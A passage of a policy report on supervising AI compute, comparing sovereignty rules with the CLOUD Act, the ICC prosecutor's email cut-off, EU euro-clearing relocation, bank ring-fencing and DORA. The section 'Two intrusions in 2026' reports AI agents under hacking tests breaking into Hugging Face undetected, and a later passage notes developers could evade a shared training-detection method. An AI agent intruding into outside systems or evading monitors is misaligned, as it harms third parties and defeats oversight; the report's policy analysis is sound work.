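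Under the act, a cloud or communications provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States. Investigators still need a warrant or another suitable legal order, which they serve on the company. The company can ask a court to cancel or narrow the order if it conflicts with foreign law, and the act sets out a specific procedure for this where the foreign country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do.

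American companies must produce their records even when the machines are abroad, so moving a file from Virginia to Frankfurt does not protect it from American authorities if an American company still controls it. This is why the EU considers who owns the provider at its upper assurance levels. It also weakens an American supervisor's case for a location rule.

The act, however, concerns only the disclosure of data, so it gives nobody the right to inspect a data centre or stop a training run. It also does not require a provider to decrypt data that it has no key for. If a developer encrypts its weights and keeps the only key, the provider can hand over only an unreadable file.

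### The prosecutor's email

Foreign governments worry about being cut off as well as about disclosure, and their usual example is Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. President Trump sanctioned him by executive order on 6 February 2025 (JusticeInfo, *Life under sanctions*). That May, Molly Quell of the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

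Microsoft (2025) did not deny that Khan was disconnected. It said it had been in touch with the court from February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated that denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both statements can be true, because the court was Microsoft's customer and Khan was one of the court's users.

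In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, went further, telling the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off (*Oral evidence*, 2026). When a member suggested that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction, Milward replied "We did", and then said that the court could switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised and asked Parliament to correct his evidence, but still maintains that the court made the decisions about access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises a report in The Register.

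Khan lost his account after the sanctions, Microsoft was involved in the process, and the rest of the court kept its service. Who took the final step is still disputed. Either way, an American order took effect in The Hague without any American official visiting a data centre.

A European-owned provider might not have protected Khan completely. Quell also reported that his bank accounts in Britain had been blocked, so American sanctions can affect services well beyond those of American technology companies. Quell (2026), in *UK watchdog upholds ICC prosecutor Khan's suspension*, reports that the United States has since sanctioned a dozen other court staff and announced that it will sanction organisations that work with the court. A European cloud company that needs American chips or dollar payments might drop such customers without being ordered to.

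Milward told the committee that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts, and that one of its products could run disconnected from the company's network for a time. Both measures could delay a cut-off, but an American court would still apply American law, and a disconnected system eventually needs updates and repairs.

### Two intrusions in 2026

The United States has the strongest legal hold on frontier AI of any country, but this did not prevent a serious incident in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

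American authorities had the legal power to question OpenAI, but they could not order a halt to something nobody had reported. A supervised compute provider might not have noticed either. It would have seen a known customer using a lot of compute in an ordinary way. Traffic to Hugging Face would not have looked suspicious, because AI developers download models from it all the time. Any warning signs would have been in what the agents were writing and doing, which a provider normally cannot see without access to the customer's code and data.

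*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* distinguishes legal authority over a system from the practical ability to observe it and act. In this case, a domestic-supervision requirement would have added little practical ability, since OpenAI was already under American jurisdiction. A supervisor would have needed access to the developer's own logs, or a rule requiring the developer to monitor its agents and report an escape within hours.

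On 10 September, Australia learned of a June intrusion into the portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. If the system behind an intrusion like this runs in another country, that country's supervisor can inspect the site, demand the records and order a halt. Australia, where the harm occurs, can do none of these things directly and may not know whom to ask.

An Australian rule on domestic providers would not solve this problem, because it would not bind a company that trains and tests its models elsewhere. A stricter American rule would strengthen the American supervisor, but it would help Australia only if that supervisor had a duty to warn other governments. Without that duty, the supervisor might be slow to warn them, since a warning could embarrass an American company and most of the damage would be outside the United States.

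### One supervisor or several

If the requirement worked as intended, one authority would oversee most or all of a country's frontier AI. For the United States, that could be most of the world's frontier AI. Any weakness in that authority would affect the whole field.

The signs that distinguish training from inference depend on current hardware and algorithms, and Heim and colleagues expect these signs to change. If the supervisor told every provider to use the same method to tell training from inference, a developer that learned to evade it at one provider could evade it at all of them.

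The supervisor could also come to share the industry's interests, because it would regulate a handful of very large companies and depend on them for information and probably for staff. Heim and colleagues suggest placing the American authority in the Commerce Department, partly because the department deals with both industry opportunity and risk. That would bring useful expertise together, but the department responsible for promoting American AI companies would also decide when to stop them.

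A supervisor with access to every provider could also misuse that access deliberately, by helping its own intelligence services steal a foreign developer's weights or by delaying the projects of companies that the government disliked. Heim and colleagues think states have a strong incentive to do so. They cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires citizens and companies to assist intelligence work, and American orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Confidential computing could reduce the danger by letting the supervisor check a few facts about a job without seeing the model.

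Defenders of a single supervisor can reply that several weak ones may see less, because qualified staff are scarce and a developer that splits a training run among countries could keep each authority from seeing the whole. Whether they are right depends on how the weaker supervisors divide the work and whether their tests differ. Suppose one well-staffed supervisor would detect a given violation 80% of the time, and each of three weaker ones would detect it 40% of the time. If all three examine the same provider independently, at least one detects the violation about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), almost as often as the well-staffed supervisor. If they divide the providers among themselves, only one of them examines each violation, and the detection rate is 40%. The rate is also 40% if all three use the same test and miss the same things.

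Having several supervisors is a useful safeguard only if their work overlaps and their methods differ. Some overlap exists today. When Microsoft runs a data centre in France, French officials can inspect the building and American officials can give orders to the parent company. If an American rule moved that work to Virginia, French officials would lose their right to inspect it, and the American supervisor would have to catch its own mistakes.

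## What happened when the EU considered forcing euro clearing to move home?

EU officials worried about foreign control of an essential financial service long before AI raised the same concern. European banks clear most of their euro interest-rate derivatives in London, where the Bank of England supervises the clearing houses. EU authorities have tried since 2001 to bring this business under their own supervision, but they have never forced it to move. In 2021, an EU regulator worked out in some detail what a forced move would cost and what supervisors would gain. The EU's effort is the best-documented attempt to bring supervision home in an industry that depends on scale.

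### Why banks clear in one place

In an interest-rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that follows the market. Banks, insurers and pension funds use swaps to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. Some swaps run for decades, so each side faces the risk that the other will fail before the swap ends.

A clearing house takes over the risk that one party to a trade will fail to pay the other. When a bank and a pension fund agree on a swap, the clearing house replaces their contract with two new ones, one with each. If the bank fails, the clearing house still owes the fund its payments. To make sure it can pay, it collects collateral, known as initial margin, from both sides, and its members also pay into a shared default fund.

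The margin depends on a bank's net position. Suppose a bank has bought €100 million of a swap from some customers and sold €90 million of the same swap to others. If one clearing house handles both, the positions cancel out except for €10 million, and at a margin of 2% the bank deposits €0.2 million. If the purchases are in London and the sales in Frankfurt, neither clearing house can count the other's contracts, so the bank deposits €2 million in London and €1.8 million in Frankfurt. The total of €3.8 million is 19 times as much collateral for the same exposure to interest rates.

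Banks have to fund that collateral, so they prefer to clear where they already have most of their positions, and the biggest clearing house tends to get bigger. According to *The Cost of Clearing Fragmentation* (Benos, Huang and colleagues, 2019), LCH in London had over 90% of the combined market in dollar, euro and sterling interest-rate derivatives in the mid-2010s.

Governments encouraged this concentration after the 2008 crisis by requiring standard derivatives to go through clearing houses. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, borrowed a line from Mark Twain to say that if you put all your eggs in one basket, you had better watch the basket. The EU's problem was that the clearing houses it needed to watch were in London.

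### The ECB's location policy

The European Central Bank (ECB) announced in 2001 that clearing houses for euro securities and derivatives should be in the euro area. *Missing pieces in the patchwork of EU financial stability regime* (Marjosola, 2015) explains that a central bank would care about clearing houses because every securities trade has a payment side, so trouble at a clearing house can spread to the payment systems that the central bank oversees. In 2011 the ECB set size thresholds above which a clearing house would have to be in the euro area.

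This was a plain location rule. The ECB never applied it. Britain, then an EU member outside the euro, feared it would eventually drive clearing out of London and challenged it in the EU's General Court. On 4 March 2015, in case T-496/11, the court annulled the rule because the ECB had no power to regulate clearing houses.

The ECB's statute lets it make regulations for "clearing and payment systems". The ECB argued that this must include securities clearing, because the failure of a clearing house could disrupt payments. The court agreed that securities clearing and payment systems were closely linked, but held that this link could not give the ECB a power that the treaties had not given it.

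Britain had also argued that the policy broke the single market's rules on free movement of services and capital. The court did not need to decide that point, so it never ruled on whether the EU could lawfully impose a location rule in another way. It noted that EU legislators could extend the ECB's powers without changing the treaties. The ECB did not appeal, and Britain dropped its two related cases as part of a settlement.

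### The power to withhold recognition

London's clearing houses became foreign ones for the EU on 1 January 2021, when Brexit took them out of the single market. EU firms must clear standard swaps at a clearing house in the EU or at a foreign one recognised by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. A 2019 amendment to the EU's derivatives law, known as EMIR 2.2, divided recognised foreign clearing houses into two tiers. ESMA largely leaves Tier 1 to the home supervisor. Tier 2 clearing houses are important to the EU's financial stability, so they must meet EU requirements and ESMA supervises them directly.

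As a last resort, EMIR 2.2 also lets ESMA recommend that the EU stop recognising a Tier 2 service if the service is so important that it could endanger the EU even while following all the rules. The European Commission can then require the clearing house to get authorised in the EU before it serves EU members, which in practice means moving that service there.

ESMA (2021) completed an assessment under this power on 17 December 2021 and identified three London services of "substantial systemic importance":

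- LCH's SwapClear, for interest-rate derivatives in euros and Polish zloty
- ICE Clear Europe's service for euro credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default
- ICE Clear Europe's service for short-term euro interest-rate derivatives

ESMA nevertheless advised against withdrawing recognition from any of them, because it judged that the costs would exceed the benefits at that time.

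### What ESMA expected a move to cost

SwapClear would have been the most expensive to move, because its users benefit from netting across currencies. Euro and dollar interest rates often move together, so a gain on a dollar swap may offset a loss on a euro swap, and LCH asks for less margin from a bank that holds both. The bank would lose that discount if its euro swaps moved to Eurex in Frankfurt and its dollar swaps stayed in London. ESMA used LCH's account data to estimate the loss for different kinds of users. Clearing members, in the first row, are mostly large banks; they deal directly with the clearing house, and everyone else clears through them.

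| EU users of SwapClear | Maximum rise in margin | Extra collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing members | 54% | €10.6 billion |
| Investment funds | 39% | €1.94 billion |
| Banks clearing as clients | 7% | about €600 million |
| Insurers | 6% | €364 million |
| Pension funds | almost none | almost none |

These are upper limits, because ESMA assumed that every currency would need separate margin, an assumption it called unrealistic. Elsewhere in the assessment, ESMA gives a second, larger figure for investment funds, €5.1 billion. The smaller figure is more likely to be right, because a 39% rise worth €5.1 billion would imply that the funds had already posted about €13 billion, more than twice what ESMA's chart shows.

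The €10.6 billion is collateral, which the banks get back when their contracts end, so their cost is what they pay to fund it until then. One clearing member assumed a funding cost of 0.5% a year in an example it gave ESMA. At that rate the extra margin would cost about €53 million a year. Even at 2% it would cost €212 million.

Moving existing contracts would probably cost more, at least at first. Even with a two-year transition, about half of the outstanding euro swaps would have to move through switch trades, in which an intermediary closes a position in one clearing house and opens a matching one in the other. ESMA estimated the cost at €0.5 billion to €3.5 billion for clearing members and €60 million to €600 million for their clients. The evidence is thin, since the estimate for clients extrapolates from eight past transfers. A rule that covered only new contracts would avoid most of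 this cost.

ICE's services would have been easier to move. For short-term interest-rate derivatives, EU clearing members and their clients would have had to post only €39 million more margin, and most contracts would have expired within two years. ESMA thought the benefits of moving this service could eventually exceed the costs. For credit default swaps, the data were too poor to estimate how much netting would have been lost.

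Large clearing members had told ESMA that they expected their margin at SwapClear to rise by between 16% and 76%. ESMA's own estimate of 54% falls within that range, so they had not obviously exaggerated the effect on themselves. But their figures would greatly overstate the effect on the rest of the market, because most insurers, pension funds and smaller banks clear mainly in European currencies and have little cross-currency netting to lose.

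Everyone involved had an interest in the answer. EU dealers expected to lose much of their business quoting prices to customers. LCH, which supplied the data, stood to lose customers to Eurex. ESMA also had an interest because it supervises LCH directly, whereas a national regulator would take the lead for a clearing house in Frankfurt.

### What the split dollar market shows

No one has seen what a forced move of euro clearing would do to prices, but dollar swaps are already cleared at both LCH in London and CME in Chicago. Benos and colleagues compared the prices of identical swaps at the two clearing houses from January 2014 to June 2016. Swaps cleared in Chicago cost more, by an average of 1 to 3.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) across seven maturities.

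They attribute the gap to customers' habits. American banks with fixed-rate mortgages seem to buy swaps mostly in Chicago, while many customers elsewhere sell them in London. Dealers buy in London and sell in Chicago. Although these positions offset each other, dealers must post collateral in both places, and they pass on the cost by charging more in Chicago and paying less in London. Other traders can't easily profit from the difference because they too would have to post collateral twice.

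When the dealer's positions in the two clearing houses point in opposite directions, the model gives the price gap as

gap = 2φσ(L − C) / (δ − |(1 − δ)(2π − 1)|)

Here L and C are the dealer's positions in London and Chicago, σ is the collateral needed per contract, and φ is the cost of funding it. The share of customers who can use either clearing house is δ. The rest can use only their local one, and π is the share of them who buy in one location and sell in the other. If buyers and sellers are balanced in each place, π is 0.5 and the second term in the denominator disappears. The more customers in each place trade in the same direction, the smaller the denominator and the wider the gap.

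The data broadly fit this explanation. The gap was wider when dealers had posted more collateral at LCH and when their own borrowing looked riskier. It was narrower when banks with access to both clearing houses did more of the trading. But Benos and colleagues had no data on trades or collateral in Chicago, so they had to infer that half of the mechanism.

At a gap of 2 basis points, customers selling swaps through LCH lost an estimated $80 million, compared with Chicago prices, over the lifetime of each day's new swaps. Average daily sales were $48 billion, and 2 basis points of that is $9.6 million a year. The swaps ran for 9.7 years on average, which gives about $93 million before discounting future payments.

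The same gap gave customers who bought through LCH a better price, and subtracting their gains leaves a net loss of about $3 million a day. The comparison with Chicago may also overstate what LCH's sellers lost, because in the model the price without a split would lie halfway between the LCH and Chicago prices. By that standard, the sellers lost about half as much, although buyers in Chicago also paid too much.

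Menkveld (2021), in *Cost of fragmented clearing*, applied the result to a split across the English Channel and estimated a cost of €50 million a day for sellers in London, or €2 million net. He scaled the dollar results by GDP, which is a rough method. Over 250 trading days, the cost is €12.5 billion a year gross or €0.5 billion net, so whether an advocate cites the gross or the net figure matters far more than any refinement of the model.

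ESMA's data suggest that the euro gap would be smaller. In 2020 the price difference between Eurex and LCH was under half a basis point for maturities up to ten years, except during the market stress of March to May. EU customers are fairly well balanced as a group, since the positions of banks that clear as clients largely offset those of insurers and pension funds. But most of the businesses that used Eurex in 2020 chose to, and a forced move would bring in others who might all trade in the same direction.

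Benos worked at the Bank of England, LCH's home supervisor, and so did Vasios while working on the project. The Bank had a stake in keeping euro clearing in London, which may be relevant, but that does not explain a price gap that anyone with both clearing houses' price curves can calculate.

### Who would decide in a crisis?

The case for moving clearing home depends mostly on what would happen in an emergency. ESMA worried that LCH might suddenly demand more margin from EU banks, or reduce the value it gave European government bonds as collateral, when the banks were already short of cash.

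If LCH itself were failing, the Bank of England would take charge and might cancel some contracts to bring the clearing house back into balance. It could choose contracts in a smaller EU currency, such as the zloty, because they would matter less to LCH as a whole than contracts in dollars or euros. Polish banks could then lose their protection against interest-rate changes in the middle of a crisis.

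EU authorities could object to this but not prevent it. Their agreements with the Bank of England provide for information and consultation, but are not legally binding and leave the Bank in the lead. At the time, the British Treasury's proposals for handling a failed clearing house gave priority to the stability of Britain's own financial system.

Foreign customers have some reasons to expect better treatment. The Bank of England would damage London's standing as a financial centre if it sacrificed them, and SwapClear's recovery plan sets out in advance how it would share losses. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, argues that EMIR 2.2 already lets ESMA supervise changes to margin and collateral rules. ISDA represents an industry that uses LCH heavily, but it may be right about LCH's own decisions. Its argument does not apply to decisions the Bank of England would make after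 LCH had failed.

Some conflict would remain even if clearing moved to Frankfurt. ESMA points out that the supervisor of an EU clearing house might put the clearing house first, while supervisors in other member states tried to protect their own banks. Under the rules then in force, the clearing house's home country might also have to bear losses that no one else could. Within the EU, however, the law obliges these authorities to cooperate and to consider each other's interests.

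### Where the business would go

Withdrawing recognition would bring those benefits only if the business moved to an EU clearing house, and ESMA could not be sure it would. Banks might choose CME, which already cleared large volumes of swaps. ESMA's agreement with the American authorities covered only Tier 1 clearing houses, so the EU could have ended up with less information and fewer powers than it had in London.

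EU banks could also keep clearing at LCH through subsidiaries outside the EU, although they would have to hold more capital. Some of their customers could switch to American or British banks that still had full access. Through those banks, the customers could keep clearing contracts in London if EU law did not require anyone to clear them.

A partial move would create new dangers. Non-EU dealers with access to both clearing houses would become the main link between them, and might withdraw in a crisis, when EU banks needed to trade. A bank with positions in both places would also be harder to monitor, because neither clearing house would know its total exposure. If the bank failed, both clearing houses might have to sell its positions into the same market at once. Eurex would also be much larger than before, with fewer members than LCH to share a loss.

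ESMA considered the EU's loss of powers in a crisis serious enough to recommend changes. But forcing euro clearing to move would almost certainly have imposed costs, and the benefits depended on where the banks went. That seems a sound reason not to force the move, even though the annual cost of extra collateral looks smaller than the headline figures suggest. This reasoning is weaker against a rule for new short-term contracts, which ESMA expected to move to EU clearing houses at low cost.

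### The active account

ESMA recommended incentives for banks to use EU clearing houses more, along with stronger powers for itself. The European Commission extended London's access in February 2022 and published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) that December. The final law, EMIR 3, dates from 27 November 2024.

EMIR 3 requires certain EU firms to keep an "active account" at an EU clearing house and to clear a representative number of trades there. The rule covers euro and zloty interest-rate derivatives and short-term euro interest-rate derivatives. It does not cover credit default swaps, because ICE closed that business in London in 2023. Firms must test each year whether the account could handle a sudden rise in activity, for instance if they had to move their positions out of London. They can still do most of their clearing at LCH.

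ESMA's *First Annual Report of the Joint Monitoring Mechanism* (2026) found a "moderate but still limited" increase in activity at EU clearing houses, particularly among smaller firms. London clearing houses still dominated most of the products concerned. The EU published the detailed standards in its Official Journal only in February 2026, so it is early to judge their effect. ESMA expects to complete a full assessment in 2027.

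The data used so far could also make the policy look more effective than it is. They cover firms in the European Economic Area but miss some of the positions of EU banks' foreign subsidiaries. If a French bank moved its swaps to a London subsidiary, its measured exposure to LCH could fall even though the group's total exposure stayed the same. New reporting rules should help to close this gap.

The account may still be useful even if volumes hardly change. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors the financial system, distinguishes the risk that a clearing house fails from the power it has over users with no alternative. A tested account in Frankfurt gives those users an alternative before they need it. But it does little to reduce the losses they would suffer if LCH failed suddenly while holding most of their positions.

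The London clearing houses keep their access for now. ESMA (2025) confirmed LCH's recognition as a Tier 2 clearing house until 30 June 2028. The power to withhold recognition remains in the law, so EU authorities can reconsider a forced move if the active account fails.

### What carries over to AI compute

The clearing case is most relevant to compute for what it shows about supervision. In both cases, a government may depend on a foreign provider for an essential service and have good access to information in normal times, but no right to decide what happens in an emergency. A rule excluding the foreign provider may also send customers to a third country where the government has less influence.

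A large compute provider can spread its fixed costs over more customers and may get better prices for chips and power, so splitting the service could lose those savings. But it would not lose netting, as splitting clearing does, because one customer's computing work does not cancel out another's. In the clearing example, positions of 100 and 90 left a net position of 10, but if European users need 100 chips and American users need 90, they need 190 in total whether one provider serves them all or two providers share the work.

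Sharing compute between regions produces a smaller saving of the same kind, because demand peaks at different times. Suppose Europe and America each need 100 chips during their own working day and 50 at night, and their peaks do not overlap. Two separate systems need 200 chips, while a shared one needs 150. That saves 25% of the chips, compared with 95% of the collateral in the clearing example, and only for work that can run farther from its users. A government should therefore not use the clearing estimates to predict what a domestic-supervision requirement would cost.

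Compute customers also depend less on each other's choices than clearing customers do. A bank wants to clear where the dealers and other customers are, so moving alone is expensive. An AI developer has no particular need to rent from the same provider as its competitors, so it can move alone if another provider has enough suitable chips. This makes it easier both to comply with a domestic requirement and to leave the country to avoid one.

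The biggest difference between clearing and AI is that developers can copy a model. A swap is in one clearing house at a time, and moving it requires a new trade. A developer can give a second provider a copy of the weights while the first keeps serving customers. An equivalent of the active account could therefore work well against a foreign cut-off. A hospital system, for example, could pay a domestic provider to keep an up-to-date copy of the model it uses, and could test once a year whether that provider could take over. The developer would have to agree, and the domestic provider would need enough spare chips.

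Localisation is less useful for preventing misuse of AI models because they can be copied. A euro swap moved to Frankfurt would leave no duplicate in London, but stopping a model in Frankfurt would not stop the copies in other countries.

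## What do rules on foreign banks and their technology suppliers show?

The EU held back from forcing euro clearing to move, but many governments already make foreign banks keep money inside the country, a practice called ring-fencing. The host country requires the bank to run its local operations through a separate company with its own capital (funds that can absorb losses) and liquidity (cash and assets that are easy to sell). The United States applies such a rule to large foreign banks, and the EU followed with a similar one.

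Supervisors and banks have long argued about whether this makes banking safer. Much of the argument also applies to computing capacity, because it concerns how far a country can rely on a reserve that another country controls.

### Separate and shared reserves

Suppose a bank has one unit in country A and another in country B. Each has a 10% chance of losing 10 in a given year, and the two losses are independent. If each unit has to survive alone, each needs a reserve of 10, or 20 in total. If they share, a reserve of 10 is enough unless both have losses in the same year, which has a 1% chance of happening.

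| Arrangement | Total reserve | Chance that at least one unit fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in each country | 20 | 0% |
| 5 in each country | 10 | 19% |
| 10 shared | 10 | 1% |
| 10 kept in A, which refuses to send it to B | 10 | 10% |

Sharing halves the reserve and adds a 1% risk, but the risk stays that low only if the parent company sends the money. If the authorities in A keep the money there, the unit in B fails whenever it is hit, while the unit in A is completely safe. B's supervisor can remove that risk by requiring a local reserve of 10, which the bank's owners must provide.

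The example also assumes that the losses are independent. If a global recession hits both units at once, they need 20 between them, and a shared reserve of 10 fails 10% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to spare computing capacity. Suppose a provider runs a medical model in four countries, with 10,000 chips in each, and every site has a 10% chance of being out of service in a given week. (Real data centres are much more reliable.) If each country had its own full reserve, the provider would need 40,000 spare chips. A shared pool of 20,000 would fall short only if three or four sites were down at once, which has a probability of about 0.4%. This saving is in addition to the one from demand peaking at different hours.

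To use the pool, the provider must already have the model's weights on the spare machines, and the hospitals must be allowed to send patients' data abroad. An establishment rule would allow this arrangement, but a location rule for hosting would forbid it, so each country would need its own spare chips.

Chips are easier to share than capital in one respect, because a country that lends chips for a week gets them back, while capital used to cover a loss is gone.

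### When regulators honour a promise to share

*Bank Resolution and the Structure of Global Banks* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2019) models the choice that A's authorities face. A bank has a subsidiary in each of two countries, and each country's regulator cares only about the outcome at home. In a crisis both subsidiaries are short of money, but one has some extra cash. For the group to survive, that subsidiary has to send half of the extra cash to the other.

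Its regulator can block the transfer. The other subsidiary then fails and the group breaks up, so the surviving subsidiary loses the benefit of shared services such as computer systems and cash management. The regulator blocks the transfer if

Δ/2 > (1 − λ)p₂V

Here p₂V is the expected value of the subsidiary's future business, and λ is the share of that value that survives a breakup. If the business is worth 20 inside the group and 16 alone, λ is 0.8 and the regulator loses 4 by refusing a transfer, so it would allow a transfer of 3 but not one of 5.

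If regulators could bind themselves in advance, sharing would always be better in this model, because the bank would need less capital and could keep its common systems. Without a binding promise, a plan to share can be worse than no such plan, because the bank holds a smaller reserve in the expectation of help. If the help does not come, the only choices left are a run on the bank or a bailout.

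A regulator may also refuse to join the scheme if it expects to pay more often than it receives. Suppose a crisis has a 10% chance of happening, the transfer would be 5, and one country would pay it in 80% of crises and receive it in the other 20%. That country's expected net payment is 5 × 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.3. Its regulator will join only if the benefits of sharing are worth at least that much.

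Bolton and Oehmke propose placing part of the reserve in each country beforehand and sharing the rest. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, already has a similar standard for the world's largest banks. Under that standard, the banks' important foreign subsidiaries must hold 75% to 90% of the loss-absorbing funds they would need as independent banks, according to a report on market fragmentation (FSB, 2019). In the two-unit example, each unit could hold 7.5 locally and the parent could keep 2.5 for whichever was hit. The total would be 17.5, not much less than 20, but the parent would have to send only 2.5, which a regulator with 4 to lose would allow.

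Bolton and Oehmke's model is theoretical, and they do not test it on past crises. They offer HSBC and Santander as examples of decentralised banks that should plan to break up in a crisis. HSBC said in its 2015 annual report that it preferred this approach and was removing critical links between its subsidiaries. This is evidence of how one bank planned, but does not show how regulators would behave in a crisis.

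Applied to compute, the model implies that a host country with fully self-sufficient local data centres is better protected against a cut-off, but that the provider's home country may then lose less by ordering one. Shared systems give both sides a reason to keep the service going. The United States has most of the world's AI compute and would expect to lend spare capacity far more often than it borrowed, so it has little reason to promise in advance to share.

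### Can ring-fencing make failure more likely?

Wilson Ervin, then a vice chairman at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, argued that ring-fencing can make banking riskier. His summary of the work, Brookings' *Understanding 'ring-fencing' and how it could make banking riskier*, describes a simulated bank with four divisions of equal size. He randomly generated a wide range of economic conditions and counted how often the bank's capital fell below a minimum. Failure was about five times as likely when each division had to rely on its own capital as when the bank could move capital freely, and about fifteen times as likely if the collapse of one division also brought down the others.

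Ervin calls the cause "misallocation risk", meaning that the bank has enough capital overall but cannot get it to the right place in time. The same effect appears in the second row of the table, where capital of 5 is locked up in each country. At least one unit fails 19% of the time, although the total of 10 would usually have been enough.

Ervin compares the host countries to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if they all do so. The first country to ring-fence gains, because its subsidiary has a local reserve and can still ask the parent for more. If the other countries copy it, the parent has nothing left to send. He proposes that host countries lower their barriers together, in return for funds placed in advance to protect each subsidiary.

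The size of his effect depends on two assumptions. Bolton and Oehmke point out that he keeps the bank's total capital the same, but a host country's demand may force the bank to raise new capital. That would move the bank from the table's second row to the first, where the chance of failure is zero, so ring-fencing would make banking more expensive but not riskier. The fifteenfold figure also assumes that failure spreads between subsidiaries, which a good ring-fence is supposed to prevent.

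Ervin's employer was subject to the American rule and stood to gain from looser rules. He anticipates the objection that his model is too crude and replies that even a 2.5-fold increase would justify a change of policy.

Evidence from Britain points the other way, though British law separates large banks' retail business from their investment banking, wherever the customers are. Using confidential data on short-term secured loans in sterling, Erten, Neamţu and Thanassoulis (2022) found in *The ring-fencing bonus* that investors lent to ring-fenced groups at lower rates, especially in times of market stress. So lenders regarded these groups as safer, but their opinion cannot show what would happen if a foreign parent failed.

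The FSB accepts that local requirements can act as firewalls, but warns that excessive ones can stop a bank from moving funds to where they are needed. Its report draws on a literature review, a survey of international standard-setters, two case studies and a workshop with 34 outside participants, mostly from the industry and universities. The FSB says it did not try to measure how much fragmentation there is or how it affects stability, so the report does not settle the dispute or prove that ring-fencing is harmful.

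### What host supervisors learned in 2008

In reply, supervisors in host countries can cite the Icelandic bank Landsbanki as an example of what happens without a local reserve. Landsbanki took savings in Britain and the Netherlands through branches, under the name Icesave. A branch is legally part of the parent bank and usually needs no capital of its own, and the host supervisor can rarely examine the parent's business at home. When Landsbanki failed in October 2008, Iceland moved domestic deposits into a new state-owned bank and left the British and Dutch deposits in the failed one.

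The British government used an anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's assets in Britain, and the British and Dutch governments paid most of the savers themselves. Sales of the bank's assets eventually covered these claims, but the host countries had no way to get the money when savers needed it, and the last payment came only in 2016.

Tabor and Zhang (2022), in *Pre-Positioning and Cross-Border Financial Intermediation*, explain why good relations between supervisors do not prevent this. In normal times, the home country, the host country and the bank all gain from cross-border lending. In a crisis, each government answers to its own public and wants local creditors to be paid first. Banks say they would never abandon a subsidiary, because other lenders would lose confidence in the whole group. Tabor and Zhang accept that this incentive is strong, but a bank may want to help and be unable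 to. If a flood destroys the assets behind its loans in country B, rescuing the subsidiary there could bankrupt the parent in country A.

They conclude that placing resources locally can support cooperation. The FSB makes a similar point: a host authority that trusts the local reserve has less reason to seize assets when a crisis begins. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority during the financial crisis, preferred subsidiaries to branches for another reason. He argued at a round table reported by Euromoney that short-term flows of money between countries can be destabilising and that subsidiaries make them less volatile.

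Ervin agrees that ring-fencing was a rational response in 2008, when no law provided for the orderly failure of a global bank. He argues that it has become less necessary because the largest banks now have to issue long-term debt that authorities can convert into new capital. He put the amount at roughly $1 trillion in the United States alone. But regulators have little experience of converting this debt at a global bank. When Credit Suisse got into trouble in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan ready to do so but arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

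A country that hosts compute should ask, as it would with a foreign bank, what it could use on the day the foreign parent or government stopped cooperating. For a bank, that is capital and cash. The equivalents for a hosted AI model would be working chips, a current copy of the weights, and local staff with the keys to run them.

### The EU's rule for technology suppliers

The closest precedent for an establishment rule on AI compute is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA covers the technology that banks, insurers and other financial firms use, including cloud services. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider how many important financial firms depend on the supplier, what those firms use it for, how easily they could replace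 it and what a large failure would do to the financial system.

Under Article 31 of DORA, financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. DORA's preamble states that the law does not require companies to store or process data in the EU, and that a supplier may keep serving EU customers from facilities abroad.

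The authorities published the first list, of 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025. It included Amazon's cloud arm, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Bloomberg, as well as European companies such as SAP, Orange and Deutsche Telekom. About half of the suppliers had American parent companies. None mainly developed AI models, although banks can use such models through the cloud companies on the list.

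The subsidiary requirement probably changed little for these companies. The authorities designated Amazon, Google and Microsoft through existing companies in Luxembourg and Ireland, and the other large foreign suppliers also had European operations. The first group's 12-month deadline passed only in November 2026, so there has been little time to see what would happen if an important supplier refused to comply, and whether supervisors would make banks stop using it.

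### What the overseers can do

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each critical supplier. It can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. If the supplier does not cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion a year, that is up to about $2.7 million a day, or about $500 million in total.

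The overseer can also inspect a data centre outside the EU if it cannot learn what it needs from the subsidiary or from sites in the EU. But the supplier must consent, and the foreign government must be notified and not object.

When an overseer finds a weakness, such as poor backup arrangements, it can only recommend a remedy. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow the recommendation or explain why it will not, and the overseer can make a refusal public. A supplier that rejects the recommendation and gives its reasons does not face the financial penalty. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts with the supplier.

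That last power is hard to use. If a bank runs its payments on Microsoft's cloud, ordering the bank to leave would hurt it and its customers long before it hurt Microsoft. The threat is believable only if the bank can move its payments elsewhere.

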